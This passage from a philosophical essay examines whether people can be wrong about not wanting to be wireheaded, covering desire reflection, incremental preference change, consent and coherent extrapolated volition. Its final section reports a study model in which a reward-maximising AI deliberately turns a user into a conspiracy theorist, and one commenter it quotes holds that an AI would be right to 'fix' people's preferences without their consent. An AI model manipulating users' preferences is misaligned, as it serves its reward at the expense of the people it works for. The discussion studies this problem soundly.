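Arntzenius supports it with a story about breakfast. You have a standing order for orange juice. Today you would pay ten cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead, but you know that tomorrow you will pay another ten cents to switch back to juice. A merchant can take twenty cents from you and bring you the juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that you could avoid this by not paying the first ten cents, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

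His principle allows tastes to change. You may like bananas better than oranges today and know that you will like oranges better tomorrow, as long as you *now* want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. The principle rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch when you know that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for it.

Ana seems to do what it rules out. Suppose she learns that someone will operate on her in May whatever she does. She now wants the current to be off in June, but she knows that when June comes she will want it on. Should she change her present desire to match the later one?

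She wants to spend June on her research, and she objects partly to the prospect of not caring about it by then. If she only wanted to enjoy herself in June, the case would be like the orange, and she would want the current on because she would expect to enjoy it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing Arntzenius's principle in the blog post *Desire Reflection* (2008), said that reflection principles for both belief and desire are plausible only if the changes come from relevant evidence and not from "knocks on the head". If you know that you will find out something tomorrow that makes you desperate to visit Hamilton next weekend, you should already want to go. But if you know that the desire will come from a blow to the head, you should perhaps cancel the ticket.

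So Desire Reflection fails for Ana in the way that van Fraassen's principle fails for the person on LSQ. Arntzenius's argument needs only a weaker version of Desire Reflection, which applies when a person's desires change only because she has updated on evidence. He defends this version with the example of a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as you, and then learns something that he is not allowed to pass on. If he tells you what to do, you should do it, and you should trust your better-informed future self for the same reason. The argument would not apply to a wireheaded friend, since he would no longer have your utilities.

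Schwarz found that Arntzenius's formula can fail even when evidence changes a person's desires. Mary can buy a $1 lottery ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, she still has a tiny chance of winning through an administrative error. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later she has forgotten whether she did, and she learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she now hopes she didn't buy it, because then she is $1 richer. She could be certain of this beforehand and still be right to buy. Schwarz keeps a version of the principle closer to van Fraassen's original wording, in which you consider how desirable something is, assuming that you will later find it desirable to a given degree.

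The desire case is also harder than the belief case. We can tell that LSQ does not work by evidence partly because the belief it produces is clearly false, since people cannot fly. We have no such clear sign that the wirehead's want is mistaken, and a hedonist will say that it is the first sensible want she has ever had. Anyone who claims that the wire altered her rather than taught her something has to show this from how it produced the want, without relying on the want being a bad one.

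### Tests that create what they test for

Philosophers have found a similar problem with dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, as a fragile glass tends to break if someone drops it. In 1994 C. B. Martin showed that a thing can lack a disposition even though it would give the response if someone tested it. He described a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a piece of metal is about to touch a dead electrical cable. The device makes the cable live at that moment and dead again when the metal moves away. Current would flow if you touched the cable, so you can find out that it is dead only by some other means.

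Philosophers now call such dispositions "finkish". They can also work in reverse. David Lewis imagined a sorcerer so fond of a glass that he would make it unbreakable the instant anyone struck it, which means the glass would survive every blow even though it is fragile.

A demonstration that gave Ana a craving would act like an electro-fink, which makes a dead cable live when it is touched. She would want the wire if she tried it, but that doesn't show that she is disposed to want it now, just as a current on contact doesn't show that the cable was live all along. Inferring otherwise is the same kind of mistake as the conditional fallacy. A bad demonstration could also act like the sorcerer and remove the disposition it was meant to test. A man who would really have been suited by the wire might find the electrode so frightening that he never wanted anything to do with it again.

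Lewis's 1997 repair is to ask whether the thing has an inner property that would help cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough during the test. The glass has one, because its molecular structure would let it shatter if the sorcerer left it alone, but the dead cable has nothing that would carry a current without the device's interference.

The question for Ana is whether the feeling of the wire would lead her to choose it if everything that now shapes her preferences stayed in place while she felt it. To know how the wire feels and otherwise remain as she is, she has to keep what she cares about and how she reasons, although her brain will change, because learning anything changes the brain. An observer may not be able to tell from her choices whether she has kept these.

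Experimenters could check for a fink indirectly. The rats in the laser experiments pursued whatever was paired with the laser, whether sugar, cocaine or an electrified rod. If Ana's demonstration took place beside an ugly paperweight and she came out wanting both the wire and the paperweight, that would be good evidence that the current was creating wants. If she came out indifferent to the paperweight, still eager to see her sister, and saying that the pleasure was far greater than she had imagined, it would be more reasonable to think that she had learned something. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a more precise device might create a want for the wire alone.

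### Reward as evidence

Most of this discussion has treated a person's wants as something she has, which experience may inform or damage. Some contributors to LessWrong instead treat a person's values as hidden quantities that she has to estimate, using the rewards she feels as evidence. On this view, when Tom enjoys sushi, he revises his estimate of what he values, rather than acquiring a new value or consulting one he already knows.

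They compare values to the temperature of a gas. Nobody can see the temperature in any single particle. A physicist infers it from how fast the particles are moving, and measuring enough of them makes her estimate very precise. Even if she knew the speed of every particle, she would still be slightly uncertain, and her estimate would depend slightly on what she believed before she looked. In the same way, a complete description of someone's brain might not quite settle what that person values.

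The view that values are hidden is the opposite of Sotala's strict position. It implies that people can be wrong about their values all the time, including about what they want for its own sake, so it makes sense to say that someone discovered she had never cared about winning. The view also supports Wei Dai's caution, because a person who has never had a certain kind of reward lacks some of the evidence about what they value.

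But the source of the reward matters. If you hold a lighter under a thermometer, it will read sixty degrees, but you won't conclude that the room is hot. An electrode that produces reward whatever Ana is doing is like the lighter. She would feel the same bliss whether or not a life in the chair served anything she valued, so the bliss gives her no reason to revise her estimate. A wirehead's request for more current was likewise no evidence when everyone would have made it. If Ana knows about the electrode, she should discount the bliss.

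A hedonist will object that the reward is itself the valuable thing, not a measurement of something else, so it cannot be wrong. Those who hold the hidden-quantity view accept that they cannot prove him mistaken. A person can treat the tampered reward as an error or as an expression of what she truly values, and both interpretations fit all the data. Two people with similar histories of rewards might disagree about the wire only because they started with different assumptions, and no further evidence would settle their disagreement.

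The comparison with the lighter also has a limit. A thermometer heated by a lighter misreads the temperature of the room but correctly measures the heat of the flame. Similarly, the current may mislead Ana about how good her life would be on the wire, but feeling it is the best possible evidence of how the wire feels. Wei Dai said she lacked this knowledge, and a brief demonstration could supply it, provided she could still discount the feeling afterwards when judging how good that life would be. A current strong enough to change how she interprets her own rewards would leave her unable to do that.

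## Sequences of changes, and who consents to them

A doctor could turn Ana into a wirehead gradually, raising her mood a little more each month and asking her permission each time. If she agreed to every step, it might seem that she had no real objection to the result.

### One notch at a time

A commenter on *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* objected to Sotala's comparison of people who refuse wireheading to someone who wants the best ice cream that is not blue. The commenter called such a preference neurotic, because wireheading has no sharp boundary. On this argument, you would probably welcome a small improvement to your mind, and once you had it, you would find the next one desirable too. Eventually you would be one level below a complete wirehead and could see clearly that you should take the last step. The commenter concluded that people who refuse at the outset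 have preconceived and probably wrong ideas about what matters, and that a friendly AI would be right to fix these people, just as it would be right to fix a depressed patient.

Sotala said his main problem with wireheading was the idea of simply existing without doing anything. He would mind much less if he could be extremely happy nearly all the time and still want to do things. So he might welcome many of the steps and refuse the first one that took away his motivation. The argument works only if he would approve of that step too.

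He might approve of it if the earlier steps had changed what he cared about. Suppose Ana has a dial with ten notches, each of which gives her 8 more units of pleasure. The first notch takes away 1 unit of her research, the second 3, the third 5, and so on up to 19 for the tenth. After the tenth, she has given up all 100 units of her research and does nothing but enjoy the current. At the start, she values a unit of research as much as a unit of pleasure. But each notch also removes a tenth of her original concern for research, so after five notches she cares about it half as much.

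| Notch | Pleasure gained | Research lost | What that loss is worth to her by then | Value of the resulting life to the original Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 107 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 4.9 | 116 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5.4 | 115 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 4.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 8 | 19 | 1.9 | 80 |

Ana approves every notch because she always gains 8 units and the loss never seems to her larger than 5.5. Yet the original Ana valued her old life at 100 and would value her final one at 80. If her concern for research had stayed the same, she would have stopped at the fourth notch.

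When a person's preferences are consistent and don't change, approving of each step implies approving of the whole. Someone who prefers tea to water and coffee to tea must prefer coffee to water. But Ana's preferences change between comparisons. After three notches she would already choose the full current over her old life, which she would not have done at the start.

A defender of the argument who says that the later Ana sees more clearly is repeating the later-approval argument. Dividing the operation into ten steps does not make it more like learning. The steps would be better evidence if Ana still cared about research as much as before and each one felt better than she had expected.

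The comparison with depression fits the early notches better than the late ones. A patient who recovers often regains interests she had before she was ill, so she could approve of the treatment by her old standards as well as her new ones. By the tenth notch, Ana has lost every interest except the electrical current.

### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky gives an example of a change that happens all at once. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. He may also foresee that he would be quite happy with his new wants, but this doesn't persuade him, since he is choosing based on what he wants now.

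Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the offer harder to refuse. In his version, Gandhi can have a million dollars for taking a small dose that makes him one per cent less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be overwhelmingly opposed to killing, so he might accept. But then someone offers him another million for another dose, and he is now slightly less reluctant to murder than when he considered the first offer. If the offers continue, he could end up willing to murder without ever having made a choice that seemed wrong to him at the time.

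Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a stopping point in advance and set a heavy penalty for passing it. If he can't do this, and he sees where the offers lead, he should probably refuse the first one.

Ana is in the same position. If she can lock her dial at the fourth notch, she should turn it that far, because she values that life at 116 and her present one at 100. If she cannot lock it, she can predict that she will go on to the tenth notch, so her choice is between her present life at 100 and the tenth notch at 80. She should then refuse even the first notch, although she would like it. The commenter would call this neurotic, but her refusal is based on a prediction of what she would do next.

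### Consent

Sotala ended his post by suggesting that a change to someone's mind might be acceptable if they would consent to it now. He said this answer seemed obvious but was "filled with pitfalls", and mentioned the anti-wirehead. Requiring consent would prevent anyone from rescuing the anti-wirehead from his agony, because he would not agree to be changed.

We could add that it is all right to undo a change that a person never agreed to. This would permit a rescue if a surgeon had kidnapped the anti-wirehead and changed him, but not if the anti-wirehead had agreed to the change in small steps, perhaps for money, as Gandhi did.

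A contributor writing as rwallace defended consent more firmly. He held that rewiring his brain could be acceptable only with his informed consent beforehand, whether a neighbour, a doctor, the government or a genie proposed it. He applied the same rule to others, saying that if Wei Dai chose to become a wirehead, he might think Wei Dai was missing out on a lot but would have no right to unplug him by force. Wei Dai replied that he had never suggested forcing anyone, and that the two of them might not disagree.

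Another contributor asked about people whose mental disabilities are so severe that they cannot consent. rwallace answered that someone would have to repair the disability before the rule could apply. This seems humane, but it makes the rule depend heavily on who counts as unable to consent. A wirehead who can think of nothing except the current might qualify. The commenter who compared refusing the wire to depression might say that Ana can't consent either.

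Even a person who freely asks for a change can get a result she would never have agreed to. Another commenter imagined Jane Doe, who wants to want to exercise and alters her own preferences. She makes the desire too strong and ends up on a treadmill day and night, never wanting to get off. Jane consented to the procedure and approves of the result, but when she consented she expected to want only moderate exercise, such as a jog before breakfast.

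So Ana's consent to the first notch is not properly informed unless she knows where the dial is likely to stop. But requiring her to approve in advance of everything she will ever come to want would be too strict. Most people at sixty have some values that would have annoyed them at twenty, and they are often right to have changed their minds. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that if opponents of polygamy heard they would approve of it in fifty years, some might be horrified and others curious about what they were going to learn.

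### Repeating the test until nothing changes

One of Sotala's readers suggested a rule that allows growth but not every kind of change. Under this rule, we ask what you would want if someone changed you in a way you *currently* want to be changed, rather than what you would want if you were more intelligent. We then ask the changed person the same question, and continue until we reach someone who wants no further changes. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point because applying the procedure again doesn't change it.

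In the reader's example, you want to care more about paperclips, but you have no opinion about how much to care about factories. Once you care more about paperclips, you want to care more about factories too, presumably because they make paperclips. The rule allows both changes.

Nobody could use this rule to turn Gandhi into a murderer in one step, since he does not want to become one. But the rule does not stop Ana from turning her dial to the tenth notch, because she wants each notch when she comes to it. At the tenth she wants no more changes, so the wirehead is a fixed point. To prevent this, the original Ana would need some say over the later steps. The reader admitted having no idea how much weight a person's present preferences should have by then, or whether the people in between should also have a say. If the original Ana decides everything, she stops at the fourth notch, but she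 also loses any chance of being persuaded out of a view she does not now want to give up.

Another commenter distrusted the whole procedure. There is a man he wants to be, and that man would in turn want to be someone else, whose opinions the commenter would not trust. He thought the problem got worse with each further step.

The reader who proposed the rule noticed another problem: the result almost certainly depends on the order of the changes. Suppose Ana's concern for research is 6 out of 10 and her concern for her sister is 7. She wants to make two changes. The first, becoming more dedicated, would add 3 to her concern for research, and she wants to make it once. The second, feeling less torn, would take 5 off whichever concern is weaker, and she wants to make it whenever the two are within 2 points of each other.

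If she becomes more dedicated first, research rises to 9 and her sister stays at 7. She still feels torn, so she takes 5 off the weaker concern, which is now her sister:

(6, 7) → (9, 7) → (9, 2)

If she deals with feeling torn first, research is the weaker concern, and it falls to 1. She then becomes more dedicated, as she had promised her colleagues she would:

(6, 7) → (1, 7) → (4, 7)

In both cases Ana has made both changes, wanted each one when she made it, and wants no further changes. But in one case she spends her evenings in the laboratory, and in the other she spends them with her sister. In either case, she would probably be sorry to hear about the other outcome. The rule doesn't determine which outcome shows what she really wanted.

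### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted for one person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He proposed that a very powerful AI act on those wishes where they agreed.

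Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says there is a sense in which Fred wants box B. As in Wei Dai's ice cream example, Fred would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation. At medium distance, Fred would need a long education before he agreed. At long distance, the present Fred would find the answer incomprehensible.

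The proposal also takes account of what people want to want. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, and does not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. Most readers will be glad of this, but partly because they disapprove of murder. If Fred were ashamed of loving music and hoped to grow out of it, it would be less obvious that his shame should override his love of music.

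Yudkowsky knew that extrapolation might not give one answer. He called it "spread" when a person's future wants are unpredictable, and "muddle" when they conflict. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you didn't get one, you are muddled. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the overall result was too chaotic, he thought the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

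Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need much better evidence to push people towards something than to warn them away from it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. So even if most of the distant versions of Ana loved the wire, the AI should hesitate to give her one. He was stricter about how ordinary people should treat each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer and not claim to be carrying out his wishes while he protests.

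Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within days, and left the correction in the essay. He came to think that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in its starting instructions, because they could make it too hard for people to replace those instructions with something better. He meant the procedure as a way of asking people what they want done, and they could answer that they want the AI to shut down.

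Nobody would have consented to this procedure before it began. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes the aim as combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species, meaning the views people might settle on after resolving the conflicts among their judgements, and finding what has the most coherent support. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this was still Yudkowsky's own wish for the world, however fair he thought it. Many people would see an attempt to put them under such a system as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that a man who offers to split a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who takes the whole pie. This is a good reason to prefer his plan to one in which programmers impose their own values, but the people affected have still not agreed to let him carry it out.

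### Whose reflection, and in what order?

A commenter on *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* thought that coherent extrapolated volition would fail because who you would become with more intelligence and information depends so heavily on how you get there. Intelligence has different parts, which someone could improve in different orders. People also form accidental associations with what they learn, which affect how they interpret what they learn next. If the AI tried to combine every possible order, the commenter expected the results to diverge almost at once and be useless. There might still be a few clear areas of agreement, and the commenter thought that a properly built system would at least do no harm.

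This could happen to Ana. If she learns about the wire the week her experiment fails, she may come to think of research as a source of misery and read every later argument with that in mind. If she learns about it a week after a success, she may find the same arguments shallow, even though she eventually knows all the same facts in both cases.

Some people who are drawn to the idea that an idealized self settles what is valuable doubt that choosing the best route would solve this, because there may be no neutral way to choose it. Imagine a novel that contains no false statements and turns most of its altruistic readers into egoists. If Ana's reflection has to include everything, she reads it and comes out caring only about herself. She will say that the book helped her see what matters, but her friends will say that it manipulated her. More facts would not settle their disagreement, because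 Ana could know in advance exactly what the book would do to her and still wonder whether to read it.

Ana could rely on her present opinions about which influences to trust, but these may conflict or be wrong. She could instead rely on the opinions she would have after reflecting properly, but to find out what those are, she first needs to know which kind of reflection is proper. Nor can she identify the right process by checking whether those who go through it approve of it afterwards, since the egoist is glad that she read the novel and the wirehead is glad that she turned the dial.

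Some people who raise this problem still imagine wiser versions of themselves, but they may treat those versions as advisors whom they can follow or ignore. On this view, Ana partly decides what to value, so there may be no hidden fact about what she values for her refusal to contradict.

The most common reply is that a process can be useful without a single right result. When the reader who proposed the fixed-point rule worried about the order of the changes, someone answered that there is no "One Glowing Solution" and that we need only find something "nice and tolerable". A person who asks three good friends for advice may get three different answers, all better than what he was about to do. Similarly, most of Ana's possible future selves might agree that she should not spend her life counting blades of grass, even if they disagree about research and family.

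I think this is a good defence of coherent extrapolated volition as a way of avoiding disasters. But if some of the tolerable versions of Ana refuse the wire, it does not show that she is mistaken. The defender of the wire needs nearly all of them to choose it, whatever order they learned things in.

The reply also suits some people better than others. A student with no firm idea of what he wants loses little by trusting a long process of reflection. Ana already has a life she thinks is worth living, so she could lose something important to her if the process left her wanting a different one.

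### AI systems that change what people want

Some AI systems can already influence the preferences they are meant to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change how a person scores its later actions. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. He scores the first at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will work to keep him one. Using initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but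 would hate the life once he had it, and an AI that served his initial preferences would keep pushing him to write.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. They count coherent extrapolated volition among the methods that pick out one set of preferences as correct, and object that choosing that set requires a moral judgement. One of their own proposals lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but when the versions disagree enough, as Bob's do, it also prevents the AI from doing anything else.

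Ana's dial passes this test up to the eighth notch, where the original Ana is indifferent between her new life and her old one. Every version of her, from the one who loves research to the one who cares only about the current, thinks the fourth notch is better than no current, and all of them would accept anything up to the eighth. The original Ana would object to the ninth and tenth, so the test rules those out, however much the later versions want them. The test would therefore allow a doctor to make Ana a good deal happier, provided he could lock the dial.
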